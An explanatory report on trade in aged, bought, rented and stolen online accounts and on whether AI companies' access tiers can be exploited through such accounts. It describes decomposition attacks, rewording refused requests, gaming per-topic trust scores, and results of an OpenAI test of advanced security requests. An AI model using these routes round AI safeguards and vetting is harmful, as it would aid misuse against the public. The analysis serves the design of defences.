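# Markets for Aged Accounts and the Risk to AI Access Based on User History

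## What does it mean to trust an account because of its history?

Many online services treat an established account better than a new one. Forums let older members do things that newcomers cannot, and shops run fewer checks on returning customers. Accounts can pass from one person to another, so people buy, build up, rent out and steal them for these advantages. The trade is familiar from social media, online games, e-commerce and advertising. It matters to companies that sell access to artificial intelligence because they must decide which users get powerful models with fewer restrictions, and a user's history is one of the few things they already know.

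Suppose two accounts ask an AI service, "Which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognize?" One account is a day old. The other is three years old, with a paid subscription, a few thousand conversations about spreadsheets and holiday plans, and no broken rules. The service refuses the new account and answers the old one.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) poses this question to illustrate a grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Refusing everyone turns the researcher away, while answering everyone leaves the service open to what security researchers call a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a plainly harmful project into harmless-looking questions and asks them one at a time. Computer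 security has the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to break into it.

Since the wording cannot settle the matter, the service looks for context. Wybitul warns against taking that context from the request or the chat history, because the user supplies both and can make them up. Part of an account's longer history is open to the same objection. The account's age depends on when it was created, and a payment company confirms the subscription, but the user typed those harmless conversations about spreadsheets.

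### What a history records

History-based access means giving an account more access, or fewer restrictions, because of its age or past conduct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a version of this for AI. Developers could vet people who want a model with dual-use abilities by asking for government identification, checking lists of known terrorists, and looking for an "overall track record of safe queries". The paper borrows the idea from banks, which sometimes review a customer's past transactions by hand.

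An account's history includes several different kinds of facts. The simplest is age, which increases whether or not anyone uses the account. Payment shows that someone had a working card or bank account, and may leave a record of a name. A clean disciplinary record shows that the service noticed no violations, though some may have occurred. The volume of ordinary use shows activity but is little evidence of its quality. On Wikipedia, a trivial correction or even an act of vandalism can add as much to an editor's edit count as a careful new paragraph.

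Ratings from other people differ from other evidence of good history because the account holder cannot produce them alone. On Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, members vote on each other's contributions, the votes add up to a reputation score, and higher scores unlock more privileges. A private AI assistant has almost nothing comparable. No other user sees the conversations, so nobody can vouch for the person having them. An AI company that wants to reward good history therefore has to rely on evidence that a single patient user can generate.

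Online card payments already use a list of such signals. When a shopper pays, the shop can send the card's issuer details about the shopper's account under a protocol called 3-D Secure. The developer documentation of Axepta BNP Paribas, a payment service, lists fields including when the customer opened the account, how many purchases they made in the last six months, how many cards they tried to add in the last day, and whether the shop has seen suspicious activity. The highest band for account age is "more than 60 days". Several fields record changes, such as the date of the last password reset and the first use of the delivery address. These fields distinguish an old account with a new password and delivery address from an old account without those changes, which a rule based only on age would not do.

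### Why services rely on it

A service collects these signals as a by-product of running, so they let it be careful at almost no cost and without asking anything of its users. Asking nothing of users probably matters more than the low cost. Wybitul puts the price of an established identity check at under two dollars per user, paid once, which a company could often afford. The bigger problem is losing customers who give up when a sign-up page asks for a passport. DomainTools, a company that tracks malicious internet domains, complains in *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) that product teams routinely weaken identity and sign-in checks to keep user numbers growing.

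Judging accounts by their history also works, at least against people who are not trying to beat it. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, writes that many platforms have found that the overwhelming majority of violating content in some categories, especially spam, comes from accounts that are new or have little organic activity. It advises platforms to withhold powerful features, such as commenting, until an account has a track record. PYMNTS's *Global Crime Rings Exploit Meta Platforms, Triggering Bank-Fraud Spike* relays a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to which seven in ten of the advertisers newly active in 2022 were promoting scams, illicit wares or "low-quality products". This suggests that new advertisers were a bad risk, but there is no comparable figure to show how much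 better older ones were, and "low-quality products" is a broad category to group with fraud.

Wikipedia adopted a mild form of the rule by vote. The Signpost (2018), the community's newspaper, reported 88.8 percent support for permanently limiting article creation to "confirmed" accounts, a status ordinary accounts reach after a few days and a handful of edits. Mistakes there do little harm, because if a vandal waits out the few days and creates a bad article, another editor can delete it.

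Abuse is more common among new accounts partly because services ban abusers. A banned spammer who wants to continue needs another account, which will usually be a new one. This pattern will last only as long as old accounts are hard to get.

### The two assumptions

A service that decides a question is safe to answer because the account has behaved well for three years is making two assumptions. The first, the same-person assumption, is that the person using the account now is the one who built its good record. The second, the same-conduct assumption, is that past conduct predicts conduct when the stakes rise.

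Sign-in is supposed to ensure that the person using an account is the same one who used it before. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the sign-in standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that successful authentication gives "reasonable risk-based assurance" of this. The assurance is reasonable because most people keep their passwords to themselves, but it weakens once someone has a reason to hand theirs over.

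The assumption that people will keep behaving as they have is safest when their past and present acts are similar. Somebody who has paid for fifty online purchases without a dispute will probably pay for the next one. A service can infer much less from three years of spreadsheet questions about what a person would do with knowledge of viral proteins, since nothing in those years gave them an opportunity or a reason to do harm. Anyone who plans a single serious misuse, and knows that the service rewards good behaviour, will behave well until then. How much the delay deters such people depends on their goal and how long they can wait.

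Suppose a service has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who would misuse the answer to a question about viral proteins. If all 1,000 ask the question, along with one in a hundred of the honest owners, about one asker in eleven means harm. Over the next three years, the service bans 900 of the 1,000 for other offences. Among the accounts that remain, about one asker in a hundred means harm, so a three-year record without a ban is useful evidence about an owner's intent.

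If 300 honest owners, about three in every ten thousand, sell their accounts to people who want the answer for a bad purpose, the risk rises to one asker in 26, although no entry in those 300 records has changed. In this case, the same-person assumption has failed. If instead nobody sells, but the original 1,000 know the rule and keep out of trouble for three years, the service bans none of them and the risk stays at one in 11. Here the same-conduct assumption has failed, and the wait has given the service no new information.

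The example also shows why an average over all users can mislead. After the 300 sales, only about one account in 2,500 is in bad hands, but the people using those accounts are the ones who ask the dangerous question. A rule that loosens safeguards therefore has to be reliable among the people who ask that question.

### Accounts, credentials and people

Talk of "trusted users" conflates three things that the trade in accounts separates: the account, the person using it, and the means of signing in. An account is a record that a service keeps, consisting of an identifier, some settings, and a log of activity. The person is whoever is at the keyboard. For the means of signing in, NIST's *Glossary* calls a password or a security device an authenticator, and reserves "credential" for the data that binds an identity to an authenticator that the subscriber possesses and controls. This section uses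 "credential" in its looser everyday sense, in which the password itself is the credential.

NIST defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator. When a service recognises a returning user, it has checked that someone knows the password or holds the device, and from that it infers who the person is. The inference is usually good, but two people can share a password, one person can run many accounts, and an account can stay open after its owner loses interest in it.

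NIST's glossary describes a pseudonymous identifier as a meaningless label that lets a service connect several visits by one subscriber without learning anything about who the subscriber is. Most records of good conduct are tied to something like this. It protects privacy considerably, which is valuable to people who don't want to identify themselves before asking about antibodies, for example. But when an account changes hands, the label stays the same, so the new user inherits the good record.

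### Four ways the assumptions fail

| Route | What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Someone pays for an account that another person built up | Same person |
| Farming | Someone creates accounts and builds a harmless record in order to use or sell them later | Same conduct, and same person too once the account is sold |
| Renting | An owner lets someone else use the account for payment | Same person |
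| Takeover | Someone gains control of the account without the owner's permission | Same person |

In practice, the routes overlap. A thief may sell stolen accounts, and a farmer may rent out the accounts they grow. In August 2026, DomainTools surveyed sites that offer accounts for many kinds of service, including AI tools. It found a markup for aged accounts and attributed most established, high-reputation ones to hijacking. It inferred this from how hard such a reputation is to manufacture in bulk. The inference is plausible, but the survey examined only the sites offering accounts and did not trace the accounts back to the people who had lost them.

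The owner's consent makes a large practical difference because a theft victim may notice and complain, while an owner who sold or rented out the account has no reason to report it. Temoshok and colleagues say that their protections address theft and are not meant to stop a subscriber from willingly disclosing secrets, and that in most cases very few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. Stronger sign-in can therefore make takeover much harder but do little to stop a willing seller.

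Economists worked out much of the logic of buying a reputation before there were many accounts to buy. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that carries their reputation, and whose customers cannot see when the name changes owner. In this model, a market in names always exists, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. Some buyers want a good name because they have not earned one. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) adds that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure, so each year of good conduct raises the price its owner can sell it for.

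Making the sale visible does not necessarily end the trade. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, found equilibria in which customers see a respected name change hands and still trust it, and in which competent firms can use the market to set themselves apart. This result is more optimistic than Tadelis's, but it applies poorly to AI accounts. A firm that buys a name usually plans to keep trading under it, while someone who buys an account to get one dangerous answer has no future business to protect. An AI company also does not have to keep trusting a sold account as Deb's customers do, and can cancel the account's standing when it learns of the transfer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists changes in account ownership among the warning signs that financial firms watch for, and suggests penalties for users who let unauthorised people into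 a registered account.

### Trust in a verified person

Identity verification checks that a real, named person or organisation is behind an account, rather than relying on the account's history. Wybitul would refuse grey-zone requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users with the right credentials. Moderate risks would require an identity check, and the viral protein question would require something like a biosafety certificate. Under that scheme, the three-year-old account in the opening example would be refused, like the day-old one, until its owner produced the certificate, while a virologist who had one could get an answer on the first day. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also bases access on identity, with anonymous use acceptable for low-capability systems, identified users for mid-level systems, and vetted organisations for frontier systems.

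Verification gives a company someone to hold responsible. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent before an incident and an audit trail after one. This modest claim is probably right, since a passport doesn't show what its holder intends. A professional certificate is more useful because it is evidence of whether the person has a legitimate use for the answer. Wybitul concedes that the system links real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that it may shut out researchers in countries that do not issue the certificates.

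Companies often use the word "trust" for both a long clean record and a checked identity. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards", which could cover both. An account with a checked identity can still end up with somebody else, and DomainTools found sellers offering accounts that had already passed identity checks. A thief who got into a verified security defender's account would also get the defender's permissions. For this reason, since 1 June 2026 OpenAI has required individual members of its programme for verified defenders to switch on its strongest sign-in protection before they use its most permissive cybersecurity models.

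## Do AI companies loosen safeguards for established users?

AI companies run several programmes that relax safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and biology, including OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. Applicants must prove who they are and explain their work. The access rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish do not relax safeguards against misuse simply because an account is old. Companies do use account history in smaller ways, such as to estimate whether a user is an adult or to set how many requests a customer may send.

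### Looser safeguards by application

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity scheme as Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and split it into two access tiers that August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to prove that the flaw is real.

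Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, protect the account with a hardware security key, and then pass an identity check. Organisations may have to describe their security work, the tasks they want help with and the workspace they will use. OpenAI reviews each request before enabling access, considering the applicant's identity, intended use, risk, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. No purchase or contract guarantees approval. Red needs a separate approval and, apart from some individual exceptions, is open only to businesses.

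Approved users still face restrictions. In an organisation, an administrator must turn on the new permissions for particular people or projects. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general-purpose models. It generally keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, where reduced refusals require Red. Red also gives access to the models OpenAI trains specifically for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Members of either tier must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and may not resell their access.

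Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) into three tiers. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers everyday security work, with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations. Anthropic asks them for outside evidence that they do this testing as part of their job, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

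| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | What changes on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity check or review of the organisation; intended security work | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses, with some individual exceptions | Separate approval with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on more models; access to security models |
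| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; description of security work | Looser cyber safeguards for defensive work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Independent proof that the team or firm does security testing | Looser cyber safeguards for authorised attacks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; work that Red Team Access blocks | Looser cyber safeguards for the highest-risk testing |

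Neither company lists a minimum account age. Anthropic tells applicants without an account to create one, set up billing and apply, and it aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. A security researcher could therefore have looser safeguards within a week of signing up, while someone with years of blameless use would still have to apply for them.

Time spent in a tier may not count for much either. In August 2026, OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it had affected. OpenAI apologized to the owners but did not accept their time as approved users in place of the missing check. They had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

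Access for biology research is narrower, and the main schemes admit institutions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Since September 2026, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to request GPT‑Rosalind, the specialised model OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A subscription does not include access to it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have agreements with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

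Anthropic was further behind in August 2026. Its Fable 5 model passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Opus 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and promised to fix this through trusted access. Under any of these rules, the age of the three-year-old account would not have given the owner who asked about viral proteins any more access.

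### How much a tier is worth

A tier is worth buying or stealing only if it changes what a model will do. OpenAI measured this for its own models in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It gave several models requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits, getting past sign-in checks and gaining extra privileges on a computer, and counted how many requests each model completed.

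GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of these requests with its safeguards on. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and offers through Red, completed 95.0 percent. The previous security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent.

Sol completed only 2.0 percent of the requests with Blue, so Blue made almost no difference on this test. OpenAI protects its models in two ways: filters outside the model screen requests, and training teaches the model to refuse. Blue removes the filters for Sol but doesn't change its training. To get a model that accepted most of the requests, OpenAI had to train one specifically to do so.

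One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Of the four setups, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester may need such a tool to check a company's defences, but thieves use similar tools to steal session tokens, which let them into other people's accounts without a password.

OpenAI did not state how many requests the test contained, and it chose advanced ones. Blue could therefore still be useful to defenders despite its 2.0 percent result, because their daily work mostly involves less alarming requests. An attacker who reworded the refused requests would probably do better than 1.5 percent on an ordinary account, which would narrow the gap.

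The test also measured whether a model complied, not how well it did the work. On another internal test, which asked models to find flaws in software and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a difficult browser flaw into a working exploit, Sol with Blue performed best at the standard length. Red mainly gives users a model that attempts tasks Sol refuses and is more skilled at some of them.

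If the test is a fair guide, a thief attempting an advanced attack in August 2026 would have gotten a great deal of extra help from a stolen Red seat but little from a stolen Blue account. Companies hold most Red seats, so individuals rarely have one to sell. OpenAI has released several models since the ones tested, and its rules for them keep the same division, with only Red loosening the safeguards on GPT-6.2.

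### Where an account's history counts

ChatGPT does use account age directly to decide which safeguards apply. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system on its consumer plans that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system's signals may include the topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed. The system also considers the age the user gave (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*).

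ChatGPT accounts that the system places in the teenage group get extra limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, these limits turn off by default, after about a week's notice, when the system decides that the user is an adult. An account's history can therefore loosen safeguards without the user applying. However, these safeguards protect the user from harmful content, and an adult rating does not give access to any cybersecurity or biology tier.

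Account age alone is weak evidence of adulthood. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, so someone who joined then at thirteen, the minimum age, could still be seventeen. OpenAI does not publish the weight it gives to each signal. Users can verify their age by sending a selfie or an ID document to Persona, an outside verification company, after which OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. If a verified account later passes to a child, age prediction will not be running to detect the change in use.

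AI providers sort developers who use their models through an API into usage tiers, which set how many requests they can send. OpenAI's top tier once required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first successful payment, according to a copy of the rule that a user posted in *How to move up in Usage Tiers* on its developer forum. OpenAI has since dropped the waiting period. It now has three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and moves customers up as their total credit purchases pass each threshold.

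Google still makes developers wait for higher tiers. According to *Billing*, its guide for developers who use Gemini models, the second tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and the top tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. The monthly spending cap is $2,000 in the second tier and at least $20,000 in the top tier. The benefits of moving from the free tier to a paid one include access to advanced models. The guide lists no change in refusals or filters for any tier.

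Even so, a higher usage tier does relax one protection, the rate limit. OpenAI says it has rate limits partly to stop malicious customers from flooding its service. Higher limits could help someone who writes spam or attacks thousands of websites, but they do little for someone who needs a single dangerous answer. OpenAI also tells customers that a usage tier does not by itself give access to every model. The company has a separate "trust tier" based on usage and payment history, but according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, it limits how much credit a customer can hold and how much an automatic top-up can add.

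Firms that build products on these models must also decide whether to loosen safeguards for established users. OpenAI suggests that they consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for "trusted customers", but does not define trust. A firm that takes the phrase to mean long-standing customers would be basing access on user history, even though the model's developer does not.

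Anthropic asks for a past record from outside its service when an organisation applies for Red Team Access. A company with its own testing team can support its application with a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, if it has run for at least 12 months. A small testing firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or similar document from the last 12 months.

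Outside organizations keep most of these records, since a registrar dates the company and a professional body issues the certificates. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. The year-old registration is the weakest evidence, since anyone can register a company and wait, but it counts only alongside the rest. Neither time requirement applies to Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals.

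Reviewers can also consider how a customer has behaved on the service. In 2025, Anthropic told customers that some of them could use models without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that block dangerous output. Anthropic vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, how it protected its information and whether it had complied with Anthropic's policies. The published description does not include a minimum length for the record of compliance.

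A bad record affects access more than a good one. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, mainly in biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if it continues beyond a set period, usually seven days. Developers can label each of their users with an identifier, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, and asks developers to make sure a blocked person cannot simply open a new account.

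That request matters because a penalty applies to the account or the label, and a person can get another one. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The figure does not show how many people used those accounts or how many came back.

Anthropic can also make its filters more sensitive for a user who repeatedly violates its policies. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may remove these stricter filters after a period with few or no violations. In the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this is the closest thing to loosening safeguards in return for a clean record. But it only restores the filters a new user gets, so it gives a buyer no advantage over opening a new account.

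Smaller providers may have different rules from these three companies. Companies also tend to keep their abuse detection methods secret, so account age could affect a filter's sensitivity without appearing in any policy. The published evidence supports only the conclusion that the largest formal relaxations of safeguards depend on verification and a stated purpose.

### Should trust come in degrees?

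Some people would go further and let a user's behaviour change what a model will discuss. One design from online discussions of AI safety would give each user a separate trust score for each sensitive topic. The score would rise with long, ordinary use and fall after deception, repeated probing or a sudden change from the user's usual behaviour. A user with a low score would get a question about why they wanted the information, or general advice, before an outright refusal.

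Scoring trust by topic is better than using a single score because three years of spreadsheet questions would earn a user no trust in virology. This partly addresses the same-conduct assumption. Anthropic's tiers already separate topics to a limited extent, since joining the Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber safeguards but not the biology ones. Detecting a sudden change in how an account is used could also help with the same-person assumption, because a new owner may write differently from the old one.

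A patient attacker could build a trust score in virology as easily as a student could, by asking harmless virology questions. Some versions of the design would even raise a user's score for reacting gratefully to a refusal, which an attacker could do by typing "thank you". The company would also have to continually judge how each person talks about weapons or self-harm. People with an unusual dialect or writing style could get low scores for reasons unrelated to their intent.

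Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper is more cautious about using behaviour. A record of safe queries is only one part of the vetting it describes, and adds to what a company knows about a named person. If that person sold the account, the company would still know whom to question.

The case for tiers in cybersecurity rests on differential access, the idea that defenders should get powerful tools earlier than attackers, or with fewer restrictions. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so defenders would lose by waiting. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models refused defenders' requests at high rates. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* recalled an open letter in which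 about 100 security researchers argued that the US government's restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 had taken the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

This argument depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If they already have an equally capable model without safeguards, refusals mostly hurt the defenders who obey the rules. If the restricted model is much more capable than the alternatives, each attacker who gets into a tier gains abilities unavailable elsewhere, so the quality of the vetting matters a great deal. The Next Web called OpenAI's bet that the window for defenders is closing reasonable but "unfalsifiable", and noted that a mistake would harm everyone who runs the affected software. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risk, both from misuse and from models that act against their instructions.

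Identity checks matter for a different reason in dangerous biology. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers to complete a project, and the company's monitoring catches one harmful request in twenty. If the first detection ends the attempt, the chance of getting all 100 answers is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so even modest monitoring stops nearly everyone. If the attacker can return under a new account after each ban, the same monitoring leads to about five bans on average, and the project takes roughly six accounts.

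An identity check makes a ban apply to a person, which keeps the attacker closer to the 0.6 percent. It would work less well if the attacker could buy accounts that other people had verified. The calculation also assumes that the project needs many answers. If a model could give most of the dangerous help in one reply, there would be only one chance to detect the misuse through monitoring, and prevention would depend mostly on the check before access.

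*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would require identity checks only as capability rises, and would give auditors and people who test models for weaknesses a separate form of access at the upper levels. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) extends managed access to specialised biology software, where the tool itself may need to be restricted.

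A further proposal, *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), would separate proof of identity from permission to use a capability. A person with a well-checked passport could still be refused a capability, for example because they lacked authority to act for an organisation or because their proof was out of date, but they would remain a verified individual. A service worried about accounts changing hands could therefore demand fresh proof for a dangerous request and leave the rest of the account alone. So far the evaluation has compared the scheme with its rivals only on paper.

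All these proposals assume that a service needs to know something about the user. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how much a service can do without that knowledge. They asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies, and varied the user's motive and the style of the refusal. Replies that gave general information but left out actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's actual motive had almost no effect on how people felt about the reply. The nine language models in the study rarely answered this way on their own.

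A company could give such partial answers to everyone, so that neither a long history nor a stolen account would get anyone a fuller one. This would probably satisfy many people who ask about viral proteins out of curiosity. However, Zheng and colleagues measured how users felt, and a professional who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs the details a partial answer omits. Better refusals could reduce the number of people who need a tier, but the remaining applicants would still have to show who they are and what they do.

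## What does it cost to buy an aged social media account?

A new social media account costs between a few cents and a few dollars. Sellers often ask several hundred dollars for an account with tens of thousands of followers. They also ask more for older accounts, although no study has measured how much age alone adds to the price.

### The price of a new account

Most large platforms text each new user a code that they must enter to finish registering, so anyone who wants a thousand accounts needs a supply of phone numbers. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell individual codes, and some also sell finished accounts. The price of a code is the closest thing the trade has to a wholesale price for a new account.

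*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, analysed a year of these prices. The data came from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a public index that collects vendors' prices every day. According to its *Methodology*, the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories at its launch in July 2024. The platforms range from social networks to online banks, and include OpenAI.

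The price of a verification code depends heavily on the country of the phone number. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices elsewhere are low partly because one SIM card works for hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can recover the cost of the card by selling codes for the most popular platforms and profit from the rest.

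A Japanese phone number costs about sixty times as much as a Russian one, but the higher price protects a platform only if buyers need a Japanese number. Facebook account buyers usually don't, because other users cannot see where an account was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local one. This probably helps explain why a verification code cost an average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram, but about 10 cents for X, Instagram or TikTok.

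The researchers also found that the price of a code rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying local accounts, which fits the pattern, but we can't tell from prices who the buyers were.

Average code prices understate the cost of a working account because codes sometimes fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21 percent of the time, and codes from another worked over 90 percent of the time. Much of the gap came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. At the average US price of 26 cents, with no refunds, each success would cost about $1.24 at the first vendor and 29 cents at the second.

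Phone checks still make accounts more expensive. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, found merchants asking 10 cents for a Facebook account without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with it. Advertised prices for verification alone were 10 to 15 cents in very large orders and 25 cents in smaller ones. Those verification prices are close to the British and American averages in 2025, so more than a decade of efforts against fake accounts does not seem to have made a phone number much harder to get.

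Governments have begun to act against the supply. Britain banned SIM farms in April 2025. By September, vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers because Russia had banned registering accounts for other people, but vendors operating from Russia still sold codes for other countries' numbers.

### What followers add

Most of the trade in established accounts happens in the open. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, with asking prices totaling more than $64 million. A less thorough manual search of the dark web found only 65 posts offering accounts. Selling an account breaks the platforms' rules but is not generally a crime, which is probably why so many sellers advertise publicly.

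The table gives the results from Beluri and colleagues for each platform.

| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers, where the seller gave a number | Share of traceable accounts no longer online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 | 5.7% |
| X | $17 | 3,077 | 18.7% |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 | 46.4% |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 | 48.0% |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 | 5.0% |

The columns describe different groups of accounts. Each platform's median price covers all its listings, but only 40 percent of sellers gave a follower count, and only 11,457 listings linked to a profile that the researchers could look up. This probably explains why Facebook has both the lowest price and the most followers. Many of the cheap listings are likely plain accounts with no audience worth advertising, while the follower counts come from sellers who had an audience to advertise.

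Buying fake followers can be cheaper than buying an account that already has followers. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) calculated the asking price per thousand subscribers for YouTube channels on one large marketplace. In some subject categories, the median was well above $16.52, the price an earlier study found for a thousand fake subscribers. The difference suggests that sellers expect buyers to pay extra for real people with a known interest.

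Some sellers also advertise an account's income. In the 2024 listings, 164 sellers reported monthly earnings, with a median of $136. *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 accounts offered in a single WhatsApp group over five months, and found that the main attraction was the promise that an account was ready to make money. Buyers hope to earn through TikTok's shop or its programme that pays creators for views. American accounts sell at a premium because a view in the United States can earn far more than one in Brazil, according to Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts*.

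Prices in the WhatsApp group ranged from 95 cents to $235. Even the most expensive account there cost less than a third of the median TikTok price on the public marketplaces in 2024. The WhatsApp accounts may have been worse, or sellers on the public marketplaces, who can list any price, may ask for more than they expect to get.

Sellers stress authenticity in their descriptions more than anything else Beluri and colleagues counted, labelling 784 accounts as authentic and 116 as having real, active users. One seller told buyers they would avoid the months it can take to build an audience. Some sellers included the email address the original owner had registered with.

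### What age adds

Age is hard to price separately because older accounts usually differ from new ones in other ways, and may have followers or a more complete profile. DomainTools' 2026 survey reported a markup for aged accounts. One shop it recorded asked $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $8 and $19 each in packs of five. That markup is large, but it comes from one seller. The survey's figures are also inconsistent, since it lists a three-month-old Gmail account at 6.6 yuan in another shop but gives that shop's starting price as 9.9 yuan.

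Beluri and colleagues recorded when the accounts in their study were created but did not compare age with price. More than 70 percent of the accounts were less than about three and a half years old. Accounts from before 2020 were therefore relatively scarce, which could raise their price. Measuring the effect of age on price would require comparing accounts of different ages that have the same platform, follower count, country and verification status.

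The nearest evidence comes from Cuevas and colleagues, who compared YouTube channels that changed identity after going on sale with a random sample of ordinary channels. The oldest visible video averaged about 20 months old on the channels that changed identity and 132 months on the ordinary ones. But after controlling for a channel's starting date, the researchers found that a longer span between its oldest and newest videos made a change of identity more likely. They concluded that buyers like channels that look established but are not necessarily old.

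That conclusion may be too strong. Owners can delete old videos before or after a sale, which would make an old channel look young. The comparison also depends on what sellers have in stock. If most people who grow channels for sale started recently, most channels on sale will be recent even if buyers prefer older ones.

An account's age can add value even when other users can't see it. Thomas and colleagues explain that services disable new accounts on weak signs of misbehaviour but wait for stronger evidence against older ones, to avoid punishing legitimate users. A buyer who plans to break the rules would therefore get more use out of an old account before losing it. Merchants advertised "pre-aged" accounts on this basis.

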